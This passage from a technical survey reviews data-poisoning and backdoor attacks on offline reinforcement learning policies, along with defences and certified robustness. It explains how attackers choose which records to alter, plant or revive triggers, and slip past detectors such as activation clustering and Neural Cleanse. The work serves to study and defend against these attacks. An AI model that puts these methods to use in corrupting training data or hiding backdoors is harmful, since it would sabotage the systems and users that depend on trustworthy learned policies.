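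Zhou and colleagues conclude that the upper limit on the error in Q can grow as Cˡ, where C is the largest single-step ratio. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, also say that extrapolation errors tend to grow exponentially with the length of the task. But an upper limit doesn't show that actual errors grow this fast, and one step of Zhou and colleagues' proof doesn't follow from their definition of C. They define C by how often state-action pairs occur, then use it to limit how often the policy chooses an action in a given state. Suppose the policy visits a state a tenth as often as the data do, but always takes an action that makes up a tenth of the records there. The ratio for the pair is 1, but the ratio for the action is 10. The proof works if C is instead the largest ratio of action probabilities.

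The attack makes small changes to the states and actions in the rarest short sequences so that they resemble common ones. In the main tests, it used no trigger and altered 1 per cent of the data, and each change was at most 5 per cent of the largest number in the original state or action. The next table shows the returns before and after the strongest version of the attack, which finds rare sequences using an agent trained on the clean data.

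| Learner | Walker2D | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,132 → 263 | 3,158 → 234 | 4,822 → 513 | 191 → 30 |
| BEAR | 2,593 → 172 | 2,119 → 131 | 4,290 → 421 | 89 → 11 |
| BCQ | 2,341 → 223 | 2,823 → 203 | 4,694 → 772 | 466 → 72 |
| BC | 744 → 62 | 3,450 → 226 | 4,017 → 400 | 384 → 70 |

The average loss is 90 per cent, or 83 per cent if the attacker finds the rare sequences from the raw data without a trained agent. The learner makes almost no difference, since every loss on the three robots is between 84 and 94 per cent. AWAC, which uses weighted imitation, lost 85 per cent on Walker2D. CQL lost 86 per cent when its targets used the reward of one step and 91 per cent when they summed the rewards of five, which fits the idea that longer sequences make a learner more vulnerable.

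These losses are surprisingly large, especially for BC. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial changes to the actions in 30 per cent of the records reduced BC's score by about half. Zhou and colleagues made much smaller changes to 1 per cent of the records, and BC's return fell by about nine tenths. They used only one random seed for each task. BC's clean return on Hopper is also odd. It is the highest among the four learners, although the data come from a half-trained policy that BC should only match.

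In another of their tests, the attacker had access to only 1 per cent of the Walker2D data but still cut CQL's return by 70 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. The rate must be a share of the accessible data, since the same test also used a rate of 5 per cent, which is more of the full dataset than the attacker could access. If so, changing about 100 of a million records, each by a few per cent, was enough to cause the drop. This result is even harder to believe, and it needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on it.

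Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the rare sequences did less damage than altering them, although both remove the same behaviour from the data. Missing coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the learner probably also learns something false from the altered records. Rare sequences were better targets than random ones or ones with high estimated values. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-value behaviour is usually common in the data, so the learner has plenty of other examples of it.

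### How the choice changes the ranking of learners

Qiu and colleagues tested the same four learners on Walker2D with five seeds, altering either random or chosen records and adding no trigger. Their simplest attack makes random changes to random records. The others make harmful changes to random records, to the records with the largest value errors, or to records in proportion to their value errors. The table shows the returns for the most concentrated version, which apparently alters 1 per cent of the records.

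| Learner | Clean | Random changes, random records | Harmful changes, random records | Harmful changes, largest errors | Harmful changes, in proportion to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

With random changes, CQL has the highest return and IQL the lowest. When the attacker chooses the records by value error, IQL has the highest return. A user who relied on the random test would pick CQL and, under the strongest attack, get little more than half of IQL's return.

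IQL's lead may be due as much to the attack as to IQL itself. The attacker computes value errors using the highest-valued next action, as plain Q-learning does. IQL never searches for that action, so the errors may pick out the wrong records for IQL. In three of seven settings, harmful changes to random records damaged IQL more than equally large changes to the records with the largest errors. An attacker who measured influence on IQL itself might do more damage. IQL's low clean return on this dataset is another reason not to treat its lead as a general result.

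*Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares random and chosen records when the attacker falsifies only actions. The attacker has no rewards, but it has a small set of expert data and trains a network to tell expert actions from others. It then uses the network's outputs to estimate how much each action contributes to its episode, measured as a *Shapley value*, the average difference an item makes when it joins each possible group of the others. The scores below are for medium-expert data.

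| Task | Learner | Clean | Random records | Chosen records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 86.7 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 92.8 | 43.4 | 18.7 |
| Hopper | CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 23.4 |
| Hopper | IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Walker2D | IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 25.7 |
| Walker2D | Decision Transformer | 107.7 | 53.7 | 27.6 |

On HalfCheetah, CQL is 18.6 points ahead of BCQ when the attacker picks records at random, but 4.5 points behind when the attacker chooses them carefully. On Walker2D, IQL leads the Decision Transformer by 8.7 points under random selection, and that lead also disappears under careful selection. The gaps under careful selection are too small to show that BCQ or the Decision Transformer is better, only that the earlier leads don't persist. On Hopper, CQL and IQL are nearly tied in both cases.

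More elaborate selection doesn't always do more damage. Selection by standard Shapley values, which ignore how the steps of an episode depend on one another, did less damage than random selection in four of the six tests. Choosing actions by their estimated advantage, which does require rewards, did almost as much damage as He, Yu and colleagues' method, except against CQL on HalfCheetah, where it did slightly more. The paper doesn't state the poisoning rate, so its scores can't be compared with those from other attacks.

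### Why a poisoning rate is not enough

Even a stated poisoning rate can be a poor guide to the damage. Qiu and colleagues apparently kept the total amount of change roughly constant while spreading it over more records. Under their strongest attack, CQL's return was 681 when they altered 1 per cent of the records and 2,693 when they altered 10 per cent. The higher rate did much less harm because each change was smaller and more of the changes fell on unimportant records.

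Choosing records carefully also does more damage when the records are removed. In Wang and colleagues' attack, harmless episodes containing the trigger partly hide a backdoor until someone deletes them. For comparison, the researchers deleted an equal number of random clean episodes and retrained the learners. For TD3+BC on Hopper, the trigger lowered the policy's score by 173 points before any deletion, 244 after the random deletion, and 934 after the deletion of the harmless triggered episodes. The chosen deletion did more damage in all six combinations of learner and task, although the random deletions used separately trained policies, so small differences mean little.

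## Which defences help, and against which attacks?

Researchers have developed two kinds of defence, largely separately. Hardened learners are designed to perform normally when some records are false, while backdoor defences are designed to find a trigger or remove its effect. Hardened learners have made large gains, especially against false next states. Backdoor defences are less dependable, and several that worked in one experiment failed in another.

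### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues found that IQL was the most robust method in their benchmark. They then developed Robust IQL, which keeps IQL's weighted imitation step and makes three changes.

The simplest change is to normalise each state dimension by its mean and standard deviation, computed over states and next states together, so that dimensions with a large range don't dominate the network's input. Fujimoto and Gu found little benefit from this on clean data, but it helped IQL considerably when the data was corrupted.

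Extreme false states can distort this step, although the benchmark's noise barely does. In a dataset of 300,000 records, a single false value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean would make that state variable's standard deviation about 1.6 times as large, which shrinks all its genuine values. A simple range check would catch such an entry.

The second change replaces the squared error in the training of Q with the *Huber loss*:

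H(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Here x is the difference between the target and the current estimate, and δ is a threshold. A record's pull on the estimate grows with its error until the error reaches δ, then stays constant. In the earlier example, nine similar records had a target of 200 and a false tenth record had a target of −1,800. The best fit was 0 under squared error, but it is 199.9 under the Huber loss with δ = 1. This protection depends on the false records being a minority. If six of the ten had the false target, the best fit would be about −1,799.

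Robust IQL's third change is to train several Q-networks and take a low quantile of their estimates, such as the second lowest of five. IQL's software uses the lower of two estimates, which normally reduces the weight of corrupted records but makes the values collapse when next states are false. If errors are normally distributed, the second lowest of five is on average 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.56 for the lower of two, so the penalty is nearly as large. But a single extremely low estimate can no longer determine the result. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty was larger for corrupted records than for clean ones.

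The next table compares the two learners on the main benchmark, with 30 per cent of the records altered. The mean for each field is calculated from the published scores.

| Altered field | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
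| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

About 60 per cent of the improvement under random corruption, and about half under adversarial corruption, comes from the tests with false next states. This fits Yang and colleagues' diagnosis that heavy-tailed targets were IQL's main problem. When they corrupted all four fields together and removed their changes to IQL one at a time, performance fell most without the Huber loss.

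Other learners beat Robust IQL in some tests. With random false actions, EDAC averages 77.1 and Robust IQL 72.7. With adversarial states on Hopper, CQL scores 78.0 and Robust IQL 50.8. Robust IQL does worst with false states, whether the corruption is random or adversarial.

### Later hardened learners

Robust IQL did less well when Xu and Chen tested it on false states and on mixtures of false states, actions and rewards. They also trained each learner's value network with sharpness-aware minimisation, the optimiser that had raised IQL's scores.

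| Learner | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| IQL with the new optimiser | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Robust IQL with the new optimiser | 39.5 | 40.1 |

Robust IQL was no better than IQL under random corruption, but much better under adversarial corruption. The tests leave out false next states, where Robust IQL has its largest advantage. The new optimiser improved both learners on average, but it made Robust IQL worse in 4 of 12 tests. On Hopper with an adversarial mixture, for example, the score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. Of the four combinations of learner and optimiser, ordinary IQL with the new optimiser was the best under random corruption.

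Robust IQL also needs a fairly large dataset. On the small datasets that Xu and colleagues used, it scored slightly lower than BC under random corruption:

| Learner | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Uncertainty-weighted MSG | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| BC | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| BC with loss weighting | 33.7 | 27.7 |
| Robust IQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |

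The Robust Decision Transformer adds three defences. During training, it randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input, so that the policy relies less on any single false value. It also gives less weight to records it predicts badly. If the distance between the predicted and recorded action is d, the record's weight is exp(−βd²), where β sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, when a prediction error is unusually large, it permanently replaces the recorded action or reward with the predicted one.

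The weighting contributed the most in the Robust Decision Transformer's ablation, and it isn't specific to transformers. Adding it to behaviour cloning raised the average score with adversarial actions from 6.3 to 12.2. The Robust Decision Transformer scored 45.3 in the same test, about twice as much as the ordinary Decision Transformer. The robust version doesn't correct false states, because predicting all the numbers in a state is harder than predicting an action.

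Another way to choose the weights is to estimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which extends the approach of Robust IQL. For each record, TRACER estimates a distribution of possible returns instead of a single value. Records whose distributions are more spread out, as measured by entropy, get less weight in training. TRACER outperformed earlier methods both when one field was corrupted and when several were.

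TRACER relies on false records producing more uncertainty than genuine ones, which Xu and Chen point out may not always happen. Another reason for caution is that uncertainty-weighted MSG, which uses disagreement among Q-networks in a similar way, failed on Xu and colleagues' small datasets. With little data, networks can disagree about genuine records too.

Robust policy expansion, proposed by He and colleagues, deals with the extreme actions that a policy trained on corrupted data may try when training continues online. It reweights the choice of actions during exploration, so it helps only users who can eventually let the policy act.

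### Using a trusted sample

A user who has some data from a trusted source can compare the rest with it. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to distinguish trusted episodes from those in the main dataset. If the classifier gives an episode a probability d of being trusted, its weight in BC is

d / (1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2

If half the main dataset is corrupted and the classifier separates clean from corrupted episodes perfectly, clean episodes have d = 2/3 and a weight of 2, while corrupted ones have a weight of 0.001. Behavioural cloning then effectively trains on the clean half. The method doesn't require advance knowledge of the type of corruption.

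Pandian and Baheri report that weighted behavioural cloning (BC) kept over 80 per cent of its clean performance with up to 60 per cent of the episodes corrupted. Ordinary BC fell below 50 per cent when about 40 per cent were corrupted.

Some of the paper's results are hard to explain. On HalfCheetah with false actions in every episode, weighted BC earned more than 10,000 points and ordinary BC about 2,500. If all the episodes are corrupted in the same way, weighted BC has no clean ones to favour. Giving them all similar weights would only rescale the loss, so the two learners should perform about equally. The weighted BC score is also about twice the 4,994 points that Dai and colleagues report for a Decision Transformer trained on clean medium data for HalfCheetah. The classifier's trusted episodes come from an expert, but according to the paper the policy doesn't train on them. These results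 need to be replicated independently.

The weighting can also make BC vulnerable to false rewards, which can't affect ordinary BC. Pandian and Baheri define an episode as including its rewards, and a classifier that receives them may give a low weight to an episode with good actions just because someone falsified its rewards. In their tests with reversed rewards, weighted BC kept 80 to 90 per cent of its baseline performance on two of the robots. A user who distrusts only the rewards can avoid this problem by leaving them out of the classifier.

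### Repairing records instead of removing them

Even a perfect filter may not restore a learner's clean performance. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, added random noise to the states and then deleted exactly the corrupted records. CQL, IQL and Robust IQL did not fully recover, particularly on small datasets. Deletion also breaks up the sequence of events, and the Decision Transformer and its robust version failed when parts of an episode were missing.

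*ADG* repairs corrupted records with diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise. A model trained directly on corrupted data would learn to reproduce the corruption, so *ADG* trains its first model only on records with so much added noise that clean and corrupted ones look almost alike. This model then estimates how much noise each original record contains, using several steps before and after it. Records with low estimates serve as clean training data for a second diffusion model, which repairs the others.

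*ADG* repairs the dataset without needing a trusted sample, and any learner can then be trained on the result. It performed about as well as a perfect filter, which no real user has, when the learner was CQL or IQL, and much better than that filter with the two sequence models.

The mathematical argument for *ADG* assumes that the corruption is normally distributed random noise. Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial changes and found that repair improved every learner on average. A fixed trigger is a different case, because identical values in thousands of records don't look like random noise.

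### Finding a backdoor

Backdoor detection in offline reinforcement learning mostly borrows methods from image classification. Gong and colleagues tried three of them on policies poisoned with BAFFLE.

*Activation clustering* records the output of the network's second-to-last layer for each observation, reduces it to three numbers and sorts the results into two groups. If one group contains less than 35 per cent of the observations, the method labels it as triggered. The *spectral* method removes a preset number of observations with unusual internal activity. Gong and colleagues set this number at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, which a real defender wouldn't know.

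They scored both methods by *F1*, which combines the share of flagged observations that are poisoned (precision) and the share of poisoned observations that are flagged (recall). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Averaged over both methods and nine learners, F1 was 0.14 on the three robot tasks and 0.34 on the driving task. If a tenth of the tested observations were poisoned, as in the dataset, flagging every observation would give an F1 of 0.18, which is higher than the methods' average on the robot tasks.

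Detection succeeded in some cases, which the average does not show. The table shows F1 for activation clustering. The Walker2D values for BC and BCQ were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Learner | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| BCQ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| CQL | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| IQL | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
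| TD3+BC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| AWAC | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gong and colleagues suggest that detection is easier in the driving task because its trigger, a white patch, differs sharply from the surrounding pixels. A network that responds to this contrast will produce unusual internal activity whenever the patch appears. The robot trigger uses speeds that also occur in normal walking, so it can produce activity similar to that of an ordinary state.

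Visibility can't be the whole explanation, since clustering failed completely for BCQ and AWAC with the same patch. A backdoor that is easy to detect isn't necessarily dangerous, either. In the driving task, clustering on IQL's network gave an F1 of 0.94, yet a 20-step trigger reduced that policy's return by only 9.1 per cent. BCQ's return fell by 54.4 per cent, and clustering found nothing. Clustering shows whether a network represents the trigger distinctly, but not how much the trigger changes the action.

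*Neural Cleanse*, the third method, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change to the input that makes the trained policy produce one particular output. It identified a trigger in only 2 of 36 policies, one on Walker2D and one in the driving task. BAFFLE's harmful action varies with the state, so there is no single output to search for.

Defences had similarly mixed results against TrojanTO, Dai and colleagues' attack on trained sequence models. Activation clustering found none of the triggered inputs. They attribute this to large differences in the model's internal activity between state, action and return inputs, which hide the smaller effect of the trigger. Clustering only the activity for states would remove these differences.

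At one threshold on HalfCheetah, spectral analysis caught every triggered state and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of normal ones. With a slightly stricter threshold it caught none, and it never caught more than 1 per cent on Hopper or Walker2D. The 3 per cent false-alarm rate is also a problem, because if a trigger appears once in a 1,000-step episode, there will be about 30 false alarms for each correct detection.

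Several defences monitor a policy while it acts instead of searching its training data. *PolicyGuard* (2026) fits a statistical model to the agent's normal behaviour and flags steps where the model is unusually uncertain. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for shifts in the probabilities that a policy assigns to its actions, and suppresses suspicious actions. The paper reports that backdoored policies show traces of these shifts even without a trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning and needs neither clean data nor access to the policy's internals, but planning usually requires a simulator, which many users of offline learning don't have.

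These three defences are designed for reinforcement learning agents in general, and in principle they apply regardless of how the agent was trained. However, they can only act once a trigger has appeared, and the agent then needs a safe alternative action.

A much simpler check uses a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the data. Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish one, which users can compare with the hash of their downloaded copy. This detects tampering after publication, but not poisoned data supplied by the publisher or an earlier contributor.

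### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the poisoned policy on clean data. In the two main tests of this defence, Gong and colleagues found that it hardly helped, while Dai and colleagues found it the most effective of the defences they tried.

| | Gong and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker adds the backdoor | Poisons 10% of the training data | Edits a trained model |
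| Policies tested | Nine learners on four tasks | A Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah |
| Clean data for fine-tuning | The records that BAFFLE had replaced | 10 episodes |
| Length of fine-tuning | 10% of the original training | 10% of the original training |
| Measure | Return with a trigger at every 20th step | Share of triggered steps with the target action |
| Result | Return changes by 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% | Success rate falls to about 4% |

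Gong and colleagues report four averages, for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and driving. They gave the defender far more clean data, so a shortage of it can't explain the poor outcome.

The way the attacker adds the backdoor is a more likely explanation. BAFFLE's poison is present from the first training step, so the network learns normal behaviour and the backdoor together. The network already fits clean data well, so fine-tuning on more of it changes the network little. None of the new records contains the trigger, so none directly corrects the response to it. TrojanTO makes a late, fairly small change to an originally clean model, and more clean training may undo that change.

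The measures of attack success also differ. After fine-tuning, the actions were still near the target, but not close enough to count as successes under Dai and colleagues' strict definition. Such actions could still make a robot fall over. The test used one random seed and one target action, so it is weaker evidence than the table might suggest.

Both groups also tried a defence that filters observations during deployment. It uses clean states to find the main directions in which states normally vary, and removes everything else from each observation before the policy receives it. Against BAFFLE, the results varied widely. On HalfCheetah, the filter raised BEAR's return under the trigger from 3,090 to 4,021, nearly its normal level, but left CQL's essentially unchanged. On Hopper, it raised BC's return from 911 to 1,502, still far below the normal 3,544. Against TrojanTO, the filter stopped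 most or all of the triggered actions, but the policies kept at most 16 per cent of their clean return, apparently because the filter also removed information they needed for walking.

Pruning, which removes parts of the network, did no better. Dai and colleagues first removed the neurons with the smallest weights. With a fifth of the neurons gone, the policies had lost most of their normal performance, but the trigger still worked every time. Removing the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger cut its success rate to 33 per cent, but the policies kept only 38 per cent of their clean return. This method also requires the defender to know the trigger.

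If a defender can identify the poisoned episodes, retraining without them is a better option. *Unlearning* methods are meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the trained policy. TrajDeleter, for example, makes an offline policy forget chosen episodes and then trains it further to stabilise it.

Unlearning can also help an attacker. Wang and colleagues revived a backdoor by deleting harmless episodes. Their attack works only if the data provider lets a contributor delete one batch and keeps the rest of that contributor's data. Removing all of it would remove the poison too. The provider could also repeat its backdoor tests after each deletion, but a test without the right trigger would still miss the backdoor.

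### Would a hardened learner resist a trigger?

No published work seems to have tested any of these hardened learners against a backdoor trigger. Their mechanisms suggest that the results would differ widely, depending on what makes a record look suspicious.

Robust IQL would probably offer little protection against BAFFLE. The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme targets, but BAFFLE's false rewards are only moderately high. Similar records in a triggered state may also all agree, so none of them is an outlier. The Q-networks would then agree too, and taking a low quantile of their estimates would barely reduce the value.

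Even a large penalty might not help, because V and the policy learn from the same low quantile. If all the poisoned records for a triggered state contain the same action, the penalty lowers V too and leaves the imitation weight near 1, as in the earlier table-based example. The penalty could reduce the weight only if clean records of similar states kept V higher.

The loss weighting in the Robust Decision Transformer has a better chance of limiting a backdoor, because it may act before the network has learned the trigger. In the earlier torque example, the correct action is 0.5 and the poisoned one is −1. A network that ignores the trigger outputs 0.5, so the poisoned record has an error of 1.5. With β = 1, its weight is only 0.11, compared with 0.99 for a clean record with an error of 0.1, which slows the learning of the backdoor at first. But if the network gradually learns the trigger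 and its output reaches −0.5, the poisoned record's error falls to 0.5 and its weight rises to 0.78, so the weighting then gives little protection.

A larger β would make the initial resistance much stronger. At β = 3, the poisoned record starts with a weight of 0.001, and the backdoor might never develop. But a genuine record with an error of 0.5 would have a weight of only 0.47, so the learner would lose some unusual but useful behaviour.

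The data correction step could help even more if it replaced the harmful action early enough. The record would then pair a triggered state with roughly the correct action, and Wang and colleagues' experiment showed that such records suppress a backdoor. But if the correction began after the network had learned the trigger, the poisoned action would match the prediction and the software would leave it unchanged.

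Neither step would help much against Kalra and colleagues' red patch, because the actions in the patched records are correct and a network that ignores the patch already predicts many of them fairly well.

Checks on whole records or sequences could find some triggers that these methods miss. Checking each number separately would miss the trigger in *CS-GBA*, because only the combination of values is unusual, but a model of how the numbers vary together might catch it. If an attacker changes an action but not the next state, the recorded movement will also not match the action. A diffusion model such as *ADG*'s could in principle use such inconsistencies to detect poison, unless the poison is so common that the model learns it as normal.

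Comparison with trusted data looks the most promising against triggers, because a trigger that never appears in the trusted sample gives a classifier a clear difference to detect. It could work even when the poisoned actions are correct. Pandian and Baheri's method gives one weight to each episode, so it is better suited to attacks that poison whole episodes, like the three demonstrations that Bühler and Schutera added to 320 clean ones. If an attacker scattered poisoned records across all the episodes, none would be clean, and the method would need a separate weight for each record.

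## What robustness can be proved?

A proof can cover every attack up to a given size, while an experiment cannot rule out a stronger attack than those tested. Some proofs establish limits on what any learner could achieve. Others provide certificates, which are guarantees computed for a particular trained policy.

### A loss that no learner can avoid

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who inspects the clean dataset and replaces a share ε of its records with anything. The task is a *linear decision process*, in which d known features describe each pair of state and action, and the expected reward and next-state probabilities are weighted sums of these features. In the simplest case, a table, each pair has its own feature. Episodes last H steps, and expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.

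For every learner, there is provably some task in which the attacker can cause a loss of return proportional to dHε. Collecting more data does not reduce this loss. The result holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner decides in advance how often each state-action pair appears in the data.

The loss grows with d because the attacker can concentrate on the rarest pair. Suppose a table has 100 pairs and 10,000 records, 100 for each pair, and every reward is 0 or 1. An attacker who can alter 0.2 per cent of the records changes 20 records for one pair, X. In the altered data, X has an average reward of 0.6 and its best rival, Y, has 0.5. Either the data are clean and X is better by 0.1, or X's true average is 0.4 and the attacker has turned 20 zeros into ones. The data are the same in both cases, so whichever pair the learner chooses, it loses 0.1 per step in one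 of them. With only 10 pairs, each would have 1,000 records, so the same 20 changes would move an average by 0.02, and the loss would be 0.01.

If the number of features d is at least 1/ε, where ε is the poisoning rate, the attacker can overwrite every record of some state-action pair, and no useful guarantee is possible. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, this happens with 20 features. A state and action in Walker2D together contain 23 numbers, and a realistic linear model would need many more features than that.

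However, the theorem describes the task that is hardest to defend, and many tasks are easier. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues built linear approximations of more realistic environments and used their margin test on them to predict which reward attacks would succeed in the original environments. The predictions were accurate, though only for online learners.

### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues' learner works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it computes the target r + V(s′) for a separate portion of the records and fits the feature weights to these targets. It does this with robust regression, which tolerates a share of false records, instead of ordinary least squares. It may then subtract a penalty for poorly covered actions, and it chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

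If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the learner needs neither a penalty nor the value of ε. With enough data, its loss is at most of order H³ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage in the least-covered direction. In the tabular case, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the records, so it is at most 1/d. The bound is therefore at best of order H³dε, which matches the unavoidable loss except for factors of H. The bound is uninformative once ε exceeds ξ.

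Real datasets rarely cover every state and action, but a weaker guarantee requires only that they cover one good policy. In the tabular case, its measure of coverage, κ, is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain that pair, much like M in the IQL bound. The loss is of order H²d√(κε), so, like the IQL bound, it falls only with the square root of the poisoning rate ε. Setting the size of the learner's penalty also requires ε or an upper limit on it.

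Zhang and colleagues proved that every learner needs this knowledge when coverage is incomplete. Suppose a one-step task has 10 records of action A, all with reward 1, and 990 records of action B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better by 0.5. If an attacker has altered 1 per cent of the records, A's true reward may always be 0. A learner that reliably finds the best action in clean data has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 in the poisoned case. A larger dataset with the same proportions would not help, but an online learner could try A a few more times.

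BC, by contrast, copies B 99 per cent of the time, so it loses almost nothing if A's rewards are false but misses nearly all of A's advantage if they are true.

### Neural networks and large numbers of features

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to value functions that need not be linear, such as neural networks. It measures the total corruption, ζ, much as in the bound for IQL, instead of counting false records. In its setting, the attacker acts during data collection, so a false next state also changes the rest of the episode.

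Their learner gives less weight to records it is uncertain about. It measures uncertainty by how much two value functions can disagree about a record while agreeing closely on the rest of the data. In the linear case, uncertainty is high when few other records have similar features, which is where an attacker can do the most damage. Each weight depends on all the others, so the learner recalculates them until they change little.

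In the linear case with n episodes, corruption adds a loss of order dζ/n, which matches the known lower bound. The learner must know ζ. Ye and colleagues say their result requires the data to cover only a single policy, but the bound also depends on how well the data explore the feature space. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) lists the result among those that need uniform coverage.

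The theory also assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true values and every intermediate target, which nobody can check for a real neural network. The practical version of the method, uncertainty-weighted MSG, did 104 per cent better than the previous best uncertainty-based learner on corrupted data, but it later failed on Xu and colleagues' small datasets.

Tran and colleagues study tasks with more features than episodes, where the earlier bounds are useless. They assume only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but the learner doesn't know which. The attacker may alter entire episodes, up to a fraction ε of them. The next table compares the loss that remains in each bound with plenty of data, leaving out constants and logarithms.

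| Learner | Coverage required | Loss due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, without a penalty | Every direction | H³ε/ξ |
| Zhang and colleagues, with a penalty | One good policy | H²d√(κε) |
| Ye and colleagues, linear case | One policy, and good exploration of the features | dζ/n |
| Tran and colleagues | Every direction | H³s√ε/ξ |
| Tran and colleagues | One good policy | H³√(sκε) |

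The papers scale features and rewards differently, so the table indicates how the losses grow but does not rank the learners.

Replacing d with s doesn't always remove the effect of dimension, because dimension can also affect coverage. If every feature is +1 or −1 at random, ξ is 1 for any number of features. But in the earlier table of 100 pairs, ξ is 1/100, and the bound still gets worse as the table grows.

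Tran and colleagues also found that the usual proof for value iteration fails when coverage is limited. The proof requires a penalty large enough for every state and action. Because the relevant features are unknown, each penalty must allow for the worst possible set of them, which makes the penalties excessive. They instead use an *actor-critic* method, which fixes a policy before evaluating it and so needs a cautious estimate only of that policy's total return from the starting state.

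This method is not yet practical because one step searches over possible sets of features, and nobody has found an efficient way to do that. A faster regression method removes another slow step but increases the loss from order √ε to order ε^¼. For ε = 0.01, this factor rises from 0.1 to 0.32.

### A guarantee by majority vote

The bounds above contain unknown constants, so a user cannot calculate from them how many false records a particular policy can tolerate. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method to compute such a number for offline reinforcement learning.

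Their software assigns each episode to one of, say, 50 parts using only that episode's contents, so changing one episode cannot move any other episode to a different part. For an Atari game, it adds up all the pixel values in the episode and takes the remainder after dividing by 50. It then trains a separate policy on each part, and the 50 policies vote on the action in every state.

Adding or removing an episode affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. In this invented vote, a tie goes to "forward":

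| | Forward | Wait | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 31 | 12 | 7 |
| 9 policies switch from forward to wait | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| 10 policies switch from forward to wait | 21 | 22 | 7 |

The action is therefore certain not to change if up to 9 episodes are added or removed, or up to 4 are replaced. In general, the certified number is half the winner's lead, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, one vote is subtracted from the lead before it is halved.

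The same count is useful to someone who suspects the dataset is already poisoned. If the attacker changed no more than 9 episodes, the clean data would have produced the same action.

Wu and colleagues also summed the votes from several recent states, which helps when the best action rarely changes. In their example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so a single changed vote can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other. An attacker who controls two policies can move at most 14 votes, which leaves the first action ahead by 22 to 20, so the certified number rises from 0 to 2. A third rule chooses how many recent states to count at each step, but the attacker can influence that choice too, and in this example the rule certifies only 1.

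The next table shows the average number of changes that could be made without altering an action, with 50 parts. Each cell gives three results, for voting on the current state, the last four states, and a variable window of states. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, while QR-DQN and C51 predict a distribution of returns instead of an average.

| Learner | Freeway | Breakout | Highway driving |
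|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 16.8 / 17.2 / 16.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 / 1.6 | 7.2 / 6.3 / 6.3 |
| QR-DQN | 16.8 / 17.3 / 17.0 | 2.1 / 1.9 / 1.7 | 6.5 / 5.0 / 4.6 |
| C51 | 16.8 / 17.1 / 17.6 | 2.4 / 2.4 / 1.9 | 8.0 / 6.6 / 6.7 |

C51 has the largest certificate in every task, but certificate size depends far more on the task than on the learner. In Freeway, the player moves forward most of the time, so the policies usually agree and earlier votes are still relevant. Breakout and highway driving require frequent changes of direction. Using votes from the last four states also made the policy much worse in these two tasks. With DQN, the average return fell from 29.1 to 13.4 in highway driving and from 60.3 to 15.0 in Breakout.

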